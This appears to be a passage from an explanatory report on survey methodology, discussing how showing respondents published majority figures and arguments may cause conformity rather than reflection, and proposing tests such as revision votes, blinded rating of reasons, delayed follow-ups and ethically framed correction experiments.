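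The display had no significant effect on policy support in the surveys, although people who used it reported slightly larger changes in their own views. Perhaps they overestimated how much they had changed. Real changes could also have cancelled out in the average, because the researchers arranged the display so that everyone saw a majority against their own side, which may have moved supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

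A developer could easily offer a second vote. After answering once, respondents would see the results and the main arguments, could revise their answer, and would say which answer they want to stand. The developer would keep the first answers as a baseline. This method lets respondents make the choice instead of the developer, but some may endorse a revised answer that they gave only to fit in.

### Telling reflection from conformity

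People who have reflected should be able to explain what changed their minds and name a good objection to their new view. But people can also explain choices they never made, as experiments cited by Chen and colleagues show. The developer can make this test of reflection more informative by randomly showing some respondents only the published figure and others only the arguments. Raters who don't know what each respondent saw then judge the reasons. If people who saw only the figure give equally good reasons for their new answers, good reasons are not a reliable sign that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

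Rating the reasons is difficult. When Goyal and colleagues had four people judge whether each of 40 statements supported or opposed a proposal, all four agreed on only 15. Judging whether someone has thought a question through is probably harder.

The developer can also ask again several months later, without showing the figure. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the shift had disappeared by the follow-up, so an immediate change may be a poor guide to a person's settled view. But people may repeat an answer because they remember giving it, and a well-reasoned change can fade as they forget the arguments. The developer therefore needs a comparison group that has answered equally often without seeing the figure.

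A third test is whether people keep their changed answers after learning that the published figure was wrong. Ordinary survey errors are too small for this test. The average of the first 50 answers would typically be off by about 3.5 points, and with a poll weight of 0.14, that would move people's answers by only half a point. The developer would need to show figures that are deliberately far from the truth. It should do this in a separate experiment with volunteers who know that some information may be false, and give them the correct figures before they leave.

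Researchers could adapt Rothschild and Malhotra's design by revealing the true figure and then asking the question again. If the gap between people who saw high figures and people who saw low ones closes, the answers depended on what people believed others thought. If the gap remains, people may have found their own reasons, or they may want to appear consistent. To separate these explanations, researchers should ask a random half of each group the question only after revealing the true figure, so that these people have no earlier answer to defend.

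People whose answers move back after the correction may be responding reasonably, since someone who treats popularity as evidence should reconsider when that evidence turns out to be false. But the developer shouldn't count such answers as independent support for the majority view, because that would count the majority's opinion twice.
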